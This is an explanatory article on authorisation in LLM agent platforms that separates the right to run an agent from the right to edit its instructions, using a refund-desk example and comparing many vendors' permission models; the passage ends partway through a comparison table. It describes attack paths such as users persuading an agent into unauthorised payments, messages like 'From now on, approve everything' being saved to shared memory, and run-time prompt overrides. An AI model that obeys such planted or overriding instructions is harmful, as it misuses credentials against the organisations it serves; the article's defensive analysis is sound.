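# Who may run an LLM agent and who may change its instructions: resource-specific authorisation in agent systems

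## What an agent is made of and how access to it is controlled

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with instructions, tools and stored state, so that it can take actions for a user as well as answer questions. Access control determines who may do what to which object in a computer system. When an organisation gives one agent to many people, nearly all of them need to use it, but only a few should be able to change its instructions, since a change affects everyone who uses the agent. Agent platforms often fail to keep these two permissions separate. Sometimes they have no rule that distinguishes them. A user may also get around an existing rule, perhaps without trying, through the agent's memory or through requests that one part of the platform sends to another.

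Suppose a company has an agent for refunds. Staff on the refund desk write to it about an order. It looks the order up, applies the company's policy and issues the payment if the policy allows one. Alice manages the desk and may edit the agent. Bob and Carol work there and may only run it. The agent can also save corrections and use them later. For example, Bob might tell it that shoes from the outlet shop have a return period of 14 days, not 30. Saving this makes the agent better at its job, but it also means that Bob's message could determine the outcome of a refund that Carol handles next week. That looks a lot like editing the agent, which Bob isn't allowed to do.

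### The parts and where each is stored

LangChain, the company that develops the agent library LangGraph, offers Agent Server, a server for running agents. Its documentation gives the location of most of an agent's parts.

| Part | In the refund agent | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that reads Bob's message and picks the next step | The agent's stored configuration holds only the model's name |
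| Instructions | "Refund up to 50 euros. Send anything larger to Alice." | The stored configuration or, in some products, a file in the memory backend |
| Tools | Order lookup, payment | Code in the deployed program or on a separate tool server |
| Credentials | The key to the payment service | A secret store outside the agent's own record |
| Memory backend | Corrections from staff | A long-term store, by default in PostgreSQL |
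| Threads | Bob's conversation about one order | PostgreSQL |
| Runs | One execution, from Bob's message to the agent's reply | PostgreSQL, with a queue that hands each run to a worker process |

PostgreSQL, a relational database, holds most of this by default. An operator can move the checkpoints (snapshots of a run's state, from which an interrupted run can resume) to another database and can replace the long-term store, but the records of agents, threads and runs always stay in PostgreSQL. So the instructions that only Alice may edit can sit in the same database as the conversations Bob adds to with each message. The storage does not keep them apart, so the checks that run before a request reaches the database have to.

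*Executing AI agent on behalf another user in LangSmith Agent Builder (Resolved)*, by the security researcher 0xn3va, describes how credentials work in Agent Builder, LangChain's no-code product for building agents (since renamed LangSmith Fleet). For some outside services, a user stores an access token in the workspace's secrets, and a tool server fetches it each time an agent calls the tool. For others, the user connects an account once through OAuth, a protocol that lets one service act on an account at another. The tool server can then generate new tokens with the same scope until someone removes the connection. In both cases, the access remains available after the person who granted it has logged off.

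### Graph, assistant, thread and run

LangGraph calls the deployed code a graph. The graph contains the agent's logic, which determines when to call the model, what to do with a tool's result and when to stop. LangChain defines an assistant as a graph with a specific configuration, such as a prompt, a choice of model and a set of tools. The refund desk's "refund agent" is therefore an assistant, and the company could build a second one for warranty claims from the same graph by saving a different prompt.

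A thread is a persistent conversation. Each run on it starts from the state left by earlier runs and updates that state. In LangChain's example, this lets an agent work out that "What about tomorrow?" refers to the weather. A run applies an assistant to a thread. LangChain's *Runs* sets out the possible pairings with two assistants and two users, and the same pairings apply to the refund desk. The refund assistant can run on Bob's thread or Carol's, and the warranty assistant can take over Bob's thread halfway through. A run can also carry its own configuration overrides.

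Agent Builder is close to the extreme case of this design. It has two graphs, one that helps users create agents and one, deep_agent, that runs them. 0xn3va explains that each new agent is a new assistant of deep_agent, so one program hosts all users' agents and is responsible for controlling access to them. Alice's refund agent and a stranger's calendar agent therefore differ only in their stored data, and a permission attached to the program as a whole would cover both.

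According to LangChain, updating an assistant creates a new version, which becomes active at once, and all later runs with that assistant's identifier use it. The update does not merge with the old version, so an editor who sends a new prompt without the list of tools also removes the tools. Earlier versions remain available, and a separate operation can reactivate any of them. Reactivating a version adds no new text, but it changes what every later run does, so it belongs with editing when the company assigns permissions.

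In larger deployments, one process receives Bob's request and another runs the agent. An API server accepts the request and puts a pending run in the queue. A worker then picks up the run, loads the graph, executes it and writes checkpoints as it goes. This separation matters for access control because the API server has Bob's identity from the connection, but the worker has it only if it is passed along with the run.

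### Authentication, authorisation and the three-part question

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides whether they may have what they asked for. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, defines authenticating as verifying an identity and authorising as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is whatever the system grants permissions to and holds accountable, usually a user or a program.

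LangChain's *Authentication & access control* describes the usual sequence. Bob logs in through an identity provider, a service that manages accounts and passwords, and receives a token. His browser sends the token to Agent Server with each request. The server checks with the provider that the token is valid, identifies Bob, and only then applies its access rules, which in LangGraph are functions the developer writes. LangChain's hosted service requires a valid API key by default, while a self-hosted server has no authentication until its operator adds it. Even after a successful login, the server still needs a rule for what Bob may do with the refund agent.

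Such a rule has three terms. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, require every request for a decision to name a subject, an action and a resource. Details of the circumstances, such as the time of day, are optional. The answer is true or false. The standard also separates the service that makes the decision from the component that requests it and enforces it, so that a company can keep its rules in one place and apply them in many. For the refund desk the requests look like this:

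- (Alice, update, refund agent): true
- (Bob, run, refund agent): true
- (Bob, update, refund agent): false

The subject and the resource each have a type and an identifier. For example, agent 7 has the type "agent" and the identifier 7. Authorisation is resource-specific when the decision depends on the resource's identifier, so Alice can be allowed to update agent 7 but not agent 8.

The actions a platform lists for each type of object limit the access rules anyone can write. LangGraph lists five actions on an assistant (create, read, update, delete and search), but running it is not one of them. Starting a run counts as an action on a thread, so LangGraph checks access to the conversation. A developer who wants a rule about who may run the refund agent has to add the agent to that check.

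### Three ways of writing the rules

Role-based access control (RBAC) goes back to Ferraiolo and Kuhn's *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992). Users are given roles, and each role permits certain "transactions", which the paper treats as procedures together with the data they touch. A bank teller and an accounting supervisor, for example, may need to write to exactly the same files and differ only in which procedure they may use to do it. Let AR(s) be the active role of user s, and TA(r) the transactions that role r allows. The model has three rules: user s can execute transaction t only if s has an active role, s is authorised to take that role, and t belongs to TA(AR(s)). These conditions are necessary, so a system may add more. Ferraiolo and Kuhn suggest a fourth rule for systems in which a transaction is a procedure without fixed data. This rule, access(AR(s), t, o, x), tests whether the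 role may use transaction t on object o in mode x, such as read or write. They thought it useful in some applications but not worth the overhead in others. According to NIST, the US standards institute where both worked, a version of the model became an American industry standard in 2004.

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) decides whether to allow a request by comparing attributes of the user, attributes of the object and conditions such as time or place with a written policy. ABAC has no single founding text, but the usual reference is NIST's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), which draws its definition from papers going back to 2004. In the guide's example, all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients. A new nurse practitioner gets access as soon as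 someone records the right job and department, without any change to the rule or the records. The refund company might write that managers may edit any agent whose department matches their own. Hu and colleagues regard RBAC as in some ways a special case of ABAC, since a role is itself an attribute.

Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) grew out of social networks, where a typical rule is that friends of friends may see a photo album. In *Relationship-Based Access Control*, Fong (2011) credits the term to Gates, who used it when setting out what Web 2.0 applications needed to protect. Fong gives the idea a formal model meant for other fields too, with health records as the test case. A role such as "manager" describes one person, whereas a relation links two entities, as in "Alice is the manager of John". Relations can also be combined, so applying "friend" twice gives "friend of a friend",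 and a rule that uses this relation lets a person's friends influence who gets access. Fong's model records relations only between people and decides access from the relation between the requester and the resource's owner. An agent platform would more naturally store relations between people and objects, such as "Alice is an editor of agent 7", and this is how ReBAC applies to agents.

### Complete mediation and the confused deputy

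Access rules help only where the system applies them. Saltzer and Schroeder call this principle complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." It applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a reliable way to identify the source of every request. It is also a reason to be suspicious of any system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the user's rights may have changed since. Two other principles from the same list recur in discussions of agents: fail-safe defaults, which means that a request fails unless a rule permits it, and least privilege, which means that every program and user has only the permissions the job needs.

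A warning in the same tutorial applies closely to the refund agent. To find out whether a man named O'Hara could get at file X, one must check whether he has access to X, whether he can change the record of who has access, whether he can change who may change that record, and so on. Similarly, Carol has no permission to update the refund agent, but one must still check whether she can change the record of who has that permission, or change who may edit that record.

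Agents make complete mediation harder to achieve. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent work, Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe that a single action by an agent may trigger effects in tools, other agents and outside services. A check on the first call does not cover all of these effects. In their example, permission to read a document need not include permission to send it on.

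Access control can also fail when the check takes place but gives the wrong answer. *The Confused Deputy*, published in 1988, illustrates this with what its author, Norm Hardy, called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates other programs, which kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory. The operators had given the compiler a licence to write files there so that it could do this. The billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the billing records were lost.

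Every component in the story worked as its makers had intended, including the operating system's check. But the system checked the compiler's authority, while the user who wanted the file overwritten had no right to touch it. The compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's permissions, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given file. Programs in this position are now called confused deputies. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify an object and permit its use. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, so a user without a ticket for the billing file could not have named it as a target.

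The refund agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds the company's key to the payment service and acts on messages from Bob, who has no such key. When it issues a payment, the payment service checks that the key is valid but not whether Bob was entitled to the refund. The agent may also have its own permission, which Bob lacks, to write to its memory backend. Hardy's compiler had fixed places in its code where a programmer could have specified which authority to use. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent instead decides what to do while it runs, based on text that mixes instructions with other content it has encountered. The developer therefore has to specify which authority to use at the boundary of each tool, without knowing which message will lead the agent to call it.

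## Running an agent and changing its instructions are different rights

The run right is permission to start runs of a particular agent, and the edit right is permission to change that agent's instructions, tools or settings for later runs. For example, Alice may be allowed to edit a refund agent that Bob may only run. Some products already grant the two rights separately. LangChain's *Introducing LangSmith Fleet* (2026) lists "can run" and "can edit" as different levels of sharing.

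"Change" can refer to an operation or to an effect. Under the first definition, Bob changes nothing as long as the server refuses his update requests. Under the second, he makes a change if anything he does alters the text the agent works from when Carol uses it. The definition should go by effect, because Carol's customers get the same wrong refund however Bob alters that text.

### What a run receives

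At the start of a run, the platform assembles text from several places and gives it to the model. Call the result the effective instructions, E. For agent a, user u and time t:

E(a, u, t) = D(a, t) ⊕ S(a, t) ⊕ P(a, u, t) ⊕ R

| Part | What it holds | Example | Whose runs receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | The stored definition | "Refund up to 50 euros" | Everyone's |
| S | Shared memory | "Outlet shoes: 14 days" | Everyone's |
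| P | Personal memory | "Bob prefers tables" | Only u's |
| R | The parameters of the run | Bob's message, earlier messages in his thread, settings sent with the request | Only this run |

The sign ⊕ means that the platform combines the parts from left to right. Platforms differ on whether a later part adds to an earlier one or replaces it. In the agents that Google's *Building Managed Agents* describes, the system instruction and the autoloaded file AGENTS.md both apply, but a system instruction sent with a run overrides the stored one. According to an answer to gdrouet in *Clarification needed*, a thread on LangChain's forum, LangGraph's server code applies the assistant's configuration first, then the thread's, then the run's, and later values override earlier ones where they conflict. Whoever starts a run can therefore override every setting that the request can carry.

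Fleet inserts AGENTS.md into the system prompt automatically, but LangChain explains that the agent has to open its other long-term files itself. If Bob changes one of those files, the change reaches Carol only if her run opens it. Nobody can know that in advance, so for access control the file belongs in S whenever Carol's runs can load it. A thread in which both Bob and Carol write also belongs in S, because Carol's next run on that thread receives Bob's earlier messages.

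### Use, personal edit and shared edit

Suppose Bob does something at time t. We can compare the effective instructions of the present run and all later runs with what they would have been if he had not done it and everyone else's requests had stayed the same.

- Bob's act is a **shared edit** if E changes for at least one other user.
- It is a **personal edit** if E changes in Bob's own later runs but in nobody else's.
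- It is **mere use** if E changes only in the present run.

If a single message does more than one of these, the one with the widest reach determines the result. A scheduled run the company has set up counts as another user's run, even though no user is present. The same test works for tools and settings by comparing those instead of the text.

Using an agent without changing its instructions requires only the run right, while an edit that affects other users requires the edit right, whatever the operation is called. The run right can usually cover personal edits too, since they don't change the agent for anyone else, but a company may still want to restrict them. If Bob's personal memory contains "skip the receipt check", the company could lose money on every refund he handles from then on.

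The definition covers only what the agent is told, and other things can go wrong. Bob can do real damage just by using the agent, if he talks it into a payment it should not make. The permissions on the payment tool should prevent that. And a shared edit may do no harm. Bob's correction about outlet shoes is helpful, but somebody with the edit right should still have a say in it.

### Orders and preferences that the agent remembers

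Suppose Bob tells an agent, "From now on, approve everything." Whether this is a use or an edit depends on where the message is saved. If the platform keeps it only in Bob's thread, it is only a use, and its influence ends when he starts a new thread. (The whole conversation counts as one use if we treat the earlier messages of a private thread as parameters of the run.) If the agent saves the sentence to Bob's personal memory, it is a personal edit. If the agent saves it to AGENTS.md or any other file that Carol's runs load, it is a shared edit. If the agent refuses and saves nothing, Bob has not made an edit.

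The wording of the message therefore cannot settle the question. A filter that looked for phrases such as "from now on" would catch harmless remarks and miss the correction about shoes, which has no such phrase. The platform should check permissions when it writes to storage, because that is when it becomes clear whose later runs will receive the text. This matters most for products in which agents can rewrite themselves, such as Fleet, where a user can change the instructions by asking in the chat.

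Suppose Bob asks for tables and the agent remembers his formatting preference. If the agent saves it in Bob's personal memory, this is a personal edit and nobody would object, but if it saves it in shared memory, this is a shared edit and Carol starts getting tables she never asked for. Bob meant no harm and may not know that the agent saved anything. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) cites a finding by Yang and colleagues that benign interactions alone can leak information from one user to another. A definition that depended on intent would miss such cases.

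The example also assumes that the platform writes to the right user's personal memory. AWS's *InvokeHarness*, the reference page for running an agent on Amazon's cloud platform, lists an optional "actor ID" for memory operations. A request can include this value to override the configured one. If an application forwards it without checking that it matches the logged-in user, Bob's preference could be saved in Carol's memory, and his personal edit would then affect another user.

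*Who Remembers What?* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from several users, argues that a deployed shared memory would need users' consent, a way for them to inspect and delete what the system has learned from them, and defences against people who deliberately write misleading lessons. The paper's design records where each memory came from, which makes inspection and deletion possible, but its experiments use synthetic users and do not test these protections.

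### Cloning an agent and changing the copy

Bob clones the refund agent and raises the limit in his copy to 500 euros. The copy is a new agent, b. D(b, t) now differs from D(a, t), but Carol runs agent a and receives exactly what she did before, so Bob has not edited the refund agent. He needed two other permissions, one to read its definition and one to create an agent. Fleet accordingly has a separate "can clone" level. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) similarly proposes that a colleague can load a shared workspace and work on it in a separate draft without changing the published version.

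This holds only if the clone, agent b, is separate from the original. If b still uses agent a's memory backend, whatever b saves becomes part of S(a, t), and Bob has an indirect write path to Carol's runs. Even with separate memory, if the clone keeps the company's key to the payment service, Bob has an agent that can pay out refunds under rules he wrote himself. This defeats the purpose of Alice's limit, even though nobody else's instructions have changed. A clone should therefore start without the original's credentials, and Bob should have to ask for them.

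### Run requests that carry their own instructions

On several platforms, the request that starts a run can also replace the agent's instructions for that run. Anthropic's *Start a session* documents this for the agents Anthropic hosts for its customers. A caller can name a stored agent and send a new system prompt in the same request. The caller can also replace the model, tools, tool servers and skills (packages of additional instructions). The new value replaces the old one completely, and an empty value removes the system prompt. The override applies only to that session and leaves the stored agent unchanged.

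AWS calls its version a harness and summarises the design as "defaults at creation time, overrides at invocation time". The examples in AWS's *Models and instructions* create a research assistant, then run it once with a terser prompt and an extra tool. Google's managed agents also accept a replacement system instruction and tool list at invocation. LangChain's *Create Background Run* lists configuration and context as fields of a run request, and either can carry a prompt if the developer has built the graph to read it from there.

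All of this counts only as use under the definition, because R replaces D for one run and Carol's later runs are unchanged. Does it require a separate permission?

Anthropic's *IAM actions for Claude Platform on AWS* lists the permissions customers can grant when they use Anthropic's service through Amazon's access control. Starting a session requires CreateSession and changing a stored agent requires UpdateAgent, so running and editing are separate permissions. But there is no separate permission for overrides, which let the person starting a session replace the agent's prompt. Overrides are sent in the same request that starts the session, so CreateSession covers both. These permissions also apply to a whole workspace, which can contain many agents, rather than to a single agent. Someone with CreateSession can therefore run any agent in the workspace with a prompt of their own.

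AWS's *Security and access controls* lists InvokeHarness and UpdateHarness as separate permissions, and a customer can grant either for one particular harness. It lists no permission for overriding the prompt. AWS makes customers responsible for controlling who may override the skills, and suggests that their applications remove the skills field from requests or accept skills only from approved sources. It gives similar advice about model settings, which the harness passes on without checking. A caller who controls these settings may be able to redirect a request and its credentials to an address they choose, so an override can be dangerous even when it affects only one run.

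LangGraph leaves the decision to the developer. According to LangChain's *RunsCreate*, the access rule for creating a run receives the assistant's identifier and the run's arguments. A developer could use these to reject requests from Bob that would change the configuration, but must think to add this check.

*Overrides*, from the voice-agent company ElevenLabs, describes the opposite default, in which overrides are off for security reasons until someone enables each field in the agent's security settings. A request that tries to replace the system prompt when prompt overrides are off fails with an error. This is a real guard, but it is set per agent, not per user. Once Alice enables prompt overrides so that her own application can use them, the setting also allows them for Bob.

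OpenAI's Assistants API offered the same feature. A run could override the assistant's default system message, according to OpenAI's *Create thread and run*. The API shut down on August 26, 2026. OpenAI also scheduled its reusable prompt objects to shut down on November 30, and in *Deprecations* it tells developers to move the prompts into their application code. Every request then carries its full instructions, and there is no stored agent to update. The right to edit the instructions is then permission to change and deploy the application.

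A platform that accepts overrides should have a third permission for them, stronger than the run right and weaker than the edit right. Overriding shouldn't require the edit right, because a developer who is testing prompts doesn't need to change the agent for everyone. It shouldn't come with the run right either, because Bob needs to run the agent but has no reason to run it without Alice's rules.

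### The argument for keeping the rights separate

The case for separation has four premises:

1. An edit changes runs that other people start.
2. It stays in force after the editor's session ends.
3. It directs the use of credentials that the editor may not hold.
4. Permission to affect one's own run is not enough to justify doing any of these things.

It follows that the run right must not include the edit right.

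Changing an agent's instructions can affect other people who run it. In LangGraph, once an assistant is updated, all later runs under its identifier use the updated version. Some platforms can limit this effect. Anthropic, for example, lets a caller tie a session to a numbered version of an agent, so a new prompt affects that caller only when they switch to the new version. By default, however, a session uses the latest version.

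A bad edit to an agent's instructions does more harm than a bad message because it stays in effect until somebody notices it and works out where it came from. A bad message from Bob spoils only one conversation, and Bob is there to see the result. Restoring an old version of the instructions helps a good deal, but Google's managed agents, still in preview, have no versioning or rollback. A company using them has to rewrite the old prompt unless it has kept a copy elsewhere.

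Running an agent, as well as editing it, can let a user draw on credentials they do not hold. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes an agent that a team shares in its chat channels. A channel member with no access to a code repository can ask the agent to read it, provided the channel's profile gives the agent that permission. Anthropic calls this unusual but considers it necessary for autonomous agents that work for a whole team. Bob likewise uses the payment key every time he issues a refund. Editing the agent's instructions would also give him control over the key in runs that he did not start and will never see.

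Giving each user separate credentials is not obviously safer than sharing one set. Fleet offers both arrangements. What LangChain calls "Claws" are agents that use one fixed set of credentials for everybody, while "Assistants" act through the account of whoever runs them. If Alice edits an Assistant that searches the team's documents, her instructions operate with Carol's access when Carol runs it, which may include pages Alice is not allowed to open. Someone who edits an Assistant therefore directs colleagues' accounts, instead of the company's credentials as with a Claw.

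The last premise applies the principle of least privilege. A team that works better when everybody can improve a shared tool, as on a wiki, can still give both rights to all its members. Because the rights are separate, the team can later withdraw one and keep the other, which is impossible if permission to run the agent always includes permission to edit it. The argument is much weaker for an agent with only one user, because edits affect no other users.

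### Whether every message is already an instruction

A sceptic might say that the two rights are not really different, because anyone who may run an agent can already instruct it. Bob can put into a message anything that Alice can put into the prompt. The model reads both as text, and nothing in how it works forces it to follow Alice's text over Bob's. If Bob can talk the agent into approving a 500-euro refund, it hardly matters that he cannot open the settings page, so the edit right protects nothing.

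This objection is largely correct for a single run. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but training only makes obedience more likely. AWS warns that its harness checks the structure of a request, not the meaning of prompts. If a run request can replace the system prompt, the objection is literally true, because Bob doesn't have to persuade the model. The company should therefore enforce the limit in the payment tool or in front of it, rather than rely on the sentence "Refund up to 50 euros". For tools that customers serve through its gateway, AWS offers policies that check every call, including the arguments. Such a rule would stop a 500-euro payment even if Bob had persuaded the model to make it.

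The objection fails once we consider other users and later runs. Bob's message is part of R in his own run. When Carol starts a run in a new thread, R contains her message, and D and S are as Alice left them. Bob's text is not in Carol's prompt, however persuasive it was. The sceptic is right that no sharp line separates instructions from other sentences, but the edit right does not need one. It depends on where the text is stored and whose runs load it, and a server can check a write to a particular record without interpreting the text.

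A bad change to an agent's instructions keeps producing wrong payments, whoever on the desk runs it. A single run can also have a lasting effect, since a refund stays paid, but that is one payment, which the payment tool could have refused.

The objection does hold when an agent can write to D or S because a message asked it to, since Bob's sentence can then end up in Carol's run. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, concludes that safety checks on each agent are insufficient when the memory can carry compromised state from one context to another. In that situation the run right includes the edit right in practice, but only because the platform fails to check a write it could have checked.

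## Why roles often fail to separate the two rights

Most agent platforms control access with roles, so a company that wants Alice to edit the refund agent and Bob only to run it starts by looking for roles that separate the two rights. Some products offer this distinction. According to LangChain, a team using LangSmith Fleet can share each agent at three levels. "Clone" lets people copy the agent and customise the copy, "run" lets them use it without modifying it, and "edit" gives them full access to its instructions, tools and settings. The team can share an agent with named people or with its whole workspace, the area where it keeps its agents. For example, it could give everyone in the workspace the run level and only Alice the edit level.

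Fleet also offers role-based control. If a customer turns it on, a user's role determines which actions they can perform, and sharing determines which agents they can perform them on. An edit must pass both checks. LangChain's *LangSmith Fleet changelog* (2026) describes a June redesign that reduced sharing to two choices, who can use an agent and who can edit it, and added an option to publish the agent as a template for others to copy. LangChain's guide to access still lists the three levels, but both versions separate the right to run an agent from the right to edit it.

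In other products the separation fails for one or more of these reasons:

1. One role covers both using and changing agents.
2. The permissions are separate but apply to every agent in a workspace.
3. The access that everyone gets by default includes creating or editing agents.
4. The permissions cover the agent's own record but not the memory, tools or sub-agents that shape its behaviour.

### One role for using and building agents

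Microsoft Foundry, a service for building and hosting agents, has separate permissions for changing an agent and using it. Users need the write permission to create an agent, add a version or switch versions, and the invoke permission to interact with an agent published as an application. But as of June 2026, none of the built-in roles Microsoft lists for hosted agents includes one permission without the other. Foundry User, Foundry Project Manager and Foundry Owner include both, while the general Azure roles Owner and Contributor include neither. To let Bob chat with the refund agent, the company would normally make him a Foundry User on the project that contains it, which would also let him rewrite the instructions of every agent in that project.

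In its general guide to Foundry's roles, Microsoft calls Foundry User the least-privilege role, so an administrator who follows the usual security advice would choose it. The administrator can avoid the problem by writing a custom role that has the invoke permission but not the write permission. Microsoft's example of a custom role does the reverse and allows only building agents. Roles have no effect on requests that authenticate with a key instead of a user's account, because the key gives full access.

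### Permissions that cover every agent

Solace Agent Mesh, a platform for connecting agents to each other and to a company's systems, separates the right to run an agent from the right to change it, but can limit only the first to a single agent. Solace's *RBAC Reference* defines each permission, or scope, by a category, a resource and a verb. The scope agent:hr-bot:invoke, for example, lets a user run only the agent hr-bot. Permissions to change agents belong to a different category, agent_builder. These scopes also have a field for an identifier, but Solace does not enforce it, so a grant applies to every agent. The company can therefore let Bob run only the refund agent, but if it lets Alice update the refund agent, she may also update the payroll agent.

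Some products use ownership to narrow the edit right. Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex Agentic Assistant Agents* describes three permissions in Cortex XSIAM, a platform for security teams. "Interact with Agents" lets users run their own agents, public agents and built-in agents. "Manage Agents" lets them create agents and edit their own, and "Agents Admin" lets them edit every agent in the organisation. This works for the refund desk as long as Alice created the agent and nobody else has to maintain it. If Carol has to cover for Alice while Alice is on holiday, the company has to let Carol edit everyone's agents.

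C3 AI's *Agent Lifecycle Management Roles and Permissions* describes a similar ownership rule for drafts, but nobody can modify an agent once it is in the store from which the company deploys agents. An editor has to duplicate it, change the draft and publish a new version, and only an administrator can update the version that is running. Ordinary users can chat with any deployed agent, but a change by one of them reaches the others only after an administrator deploys it. The administrator role still covers all agents, so it cannot give Alice the right to deploy changes to only the refund agent.

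Moveworks sells AI assistants for workplaces. According to its *Sharing & Permissions (Agent Studio RBAC) is now in Controlled Availability* (2026), every developer in a customer's Agent Studio could until recently see, edit and publish every asset, including connections to sensitive personnel systems. The company says the only safe option was to restrict Agent Studio to a few trusted engineers. Since June 2026, selected customers have been able to assign four roles (manager, developer, operator and viewer) for a single folder or asset. To run an asset, a user also needs permission to use every action and connector it calls. The new permissions do not yet cover external tool servers, and administrators can assign them only to individuals, not groups.

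### Defaults that include the edit right

Having separate permissions for running and editing agents helps little if everyone receives both. Mastra's *Access control* describes two roles for Agent Builder, a part of the Mastra agent framework in which users create agents without programming. Administrators can do everything, while members are meant only to browse agents and skills, fill in selection menus and chat with the Builder agent. But the suggested permissions for members include `stored-agents:*`, where the asterisk covers creating, editing, deleting and publishing. An administrator who copies the example configuration therefore gives every member the right to edit. This right applies to all stored agents, because a Mastra permission consists only of a resource type and an action and cannot include an agent's identifier.

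An administrator can correct this by giving most members only the read permission for stored agents, but only if the company has connected a service that supplies the roles. Without that service, every logged-in user has full access to Agent Builder. Without authentication, anyone who can reach the server has full access.

According to LangChain, every workspace member on LangSmith's Plus plan is a Workspace Admin, a role with full permissions for every type of resource in the workspace. Only the Enterprise plan offers more limited workspace roles and lets customers define their own. A Plus customer that uses Fleet therefore has to rely on the sharing level to stop Bob from editing the refund agent.

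A default can also be attached to the agent instead of the user. Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, gives each agent in its Agent Builder one of three levels. Anyone can view and edit a Public agent. Anyone can view a Shared agent, but only its owner, an administrator or someone with individual edit access can change it. Only the owner, administrators and people they have added can access a Private agent. According to Elastic, new agents were Public in version 9.4 and are now Private by default, but the change does not affect existing agents, and agents created before these levels existed are Public. A company that upgrades still has to review its old agents one by one.

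"Anyone" is somewhat narrower than it sounds, because Elastic also checks the user's role. Using agents requires the Read privilege, and editing them requires a separate privilege for creating and editing agents, so Bob cannot edit even a Public agent with Read alone. But Elastic's built-in default agent is always Public, and not even an administrator can change that. In the product's interface, users without the editing privilege can use only the default agent of their space (Elastic's name for a workspace). Unless someone chooses a different default, these users all depend on an agent that everyone with the editing privilege can change.

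The right to create an agent is less dangerous than the right to edit a shared one. If Bob creates an agent, it affects nobody else until he shares it. By default, every role in Langdock, a workplace AI product, can create assistants, but only editors and administrators can share them with the whole workspace (*Workspace Roles*).

### Memory, tools and sub-agents outside the permission

Azure SRE Agent, which helps engineers investigate and repair system failures, separates using from editing more strictly than almost any other product. According to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, a Standard User can chat with the agent but cannot create or edit custom agents, while an Author can create and edit them but cannot chat. Someone who needs to do both must have both roles or be an administrator. These roles apply only to the particular SRE Agent to which Azure attaches them.

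The weak point is the knowledge the agent keeps between conversations. Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge* describes a file, overview.md, that automatically enters the system prompt at the start of every conversation. When a user asks the agent in the chat to save something to its knowledge, the agent creates or updates a file on the subject and links it from overview.md. A Standard User, who has no right to edit a custom agent, can therefore make a shared edit that changes what the agent receives in a colleague's next conversation. According to Microsoft, short facts saved with a separate chat command are also shared with the team.

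This may be a sensible choice for an incident team. The first engineers to respond learn, for example, that a service cannot grow past ten copies or that a restart did not help, and the agent is more useful if it remembers these things. But an organisation that reads only the role table would wrongly conclude that Standard Users cannot influence how the agent behaves for others.

In the same product, the permission needed to add a code repository depends on the route into the system. Authors cannot add one through Azure's web portal, which requires the memory-writing permission, but they can through Azure's general management interface, which requires a different permission that they have. Microsoft says the split is intentional but "surprising in practice", and advises customers not to rely on it.

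According to *Memory permissions and governance* from ThoughtSpot, a data analysis company, any user of its agent, Spotter, can write personal memory from a conversation, but writing shared memory requires an additional permission. An administrator can limit that permission to one data model (a description of a particular set of business data). Bob could save his preference for tables, but he would need the additional permission to save a rule that Carol's conversations also use.

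LangChain's *Two different types of agent authorization* (March 2026) explains that people who share an agent in Fleet choose whether others can edit it, "including its memory". Fleet had no user-specific memory at the time, though LangChain planned to add it. The edit restriction protects the memory only if Fleet also applies it when the agent itself saves something during a run by a user who can't edit the agent.

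Tools can cause the same problem, because an agent's behaviour also depends on what its tools do. LangChain's guide to agent settings says that when a Fleet agent is shared with the workspace, other users cannot change which tools it has. But LangChain's *Access & oversight* lists a separate permission for modifying the configuration of tool servers, which applies across the workspace unless an Enterprise customer adds a policy for particular servers. If Bob had this permission, he could change the server behind the refund agent's order lookup with only the run level on the agent. Cortex XSIAM likewise has a separate "Manage Actions" permission for the operations that agents carry out, including their parameters and descriptions. Changing an action may change every agent that uses it.

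Snowflake and ServiceNow check permissions on tools as well as on agents. ServiceNow, whose software companies use to manage internal services, can narrow the user's roles at each stage of a task. If U is the set of roles that Bob has, W the set that the workflow allows and A the set that the agent allows, then the agent works with

U ∩ W ∩ A,

the roles that appear in all three. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* explains that the platform compares each tool's access list with these remaining roles. An administrator can instead make the agent run under a fixed identity, in which case it has all of that identity's roles. These checks limit what a run can do and which tools it can reach. They do not settle who may change the agent's instructions, so a company that has configured them carefully still needs a rule for editing.

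Solace checks less of what happens within a run. Permission to run an agent includes nearly all the built-in tools configured on it, although custom tools can require their own permissions. When a workflow calls several agents, Solace checks the user's permission once, at the start, so permission to run the workflow also lets Bob use agents that he has no permission to run directly.

### Products that separate the rights well

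Snowflake's cloud database treats an agent as a database object, like a table. Snowflake's *Access control and authentication* lists a USAGE privilege for querying an agent and a MODIFY privilege for updating or deleting it. An administrator can grant a role either privilege on a single named agent. Viewing other people's conversations requires a third privilege, MONITOR. The agent also works with its caller's roles, so the caller needs access to the data and functions behind each tool. If the caller lacks access to one tool, the agent by default continues with the others and reports a warning.

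Dialogflow CX, Google's product for building chatbots and voice agents, distinguishes session access, which covers requests made during a conversation, from edit access. Roles normally apply to a whole project, but Google Cloud's *Access control* shows how an administrator can add a condition that limits a role to one agent. A company can also let someone edit only one flow, which is a part of the agent's conversation. These rules limit what people can do, and the permissions of an agent's own identity need to be considered separately.

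The table compares these products with six of those discussed above.

| Product | Run right | Edit right | Can a company grant each for one agent? | Do the permissions cover memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain Fleet | Run level | Edit level | Yes, both | Yes, as part of the edit level |
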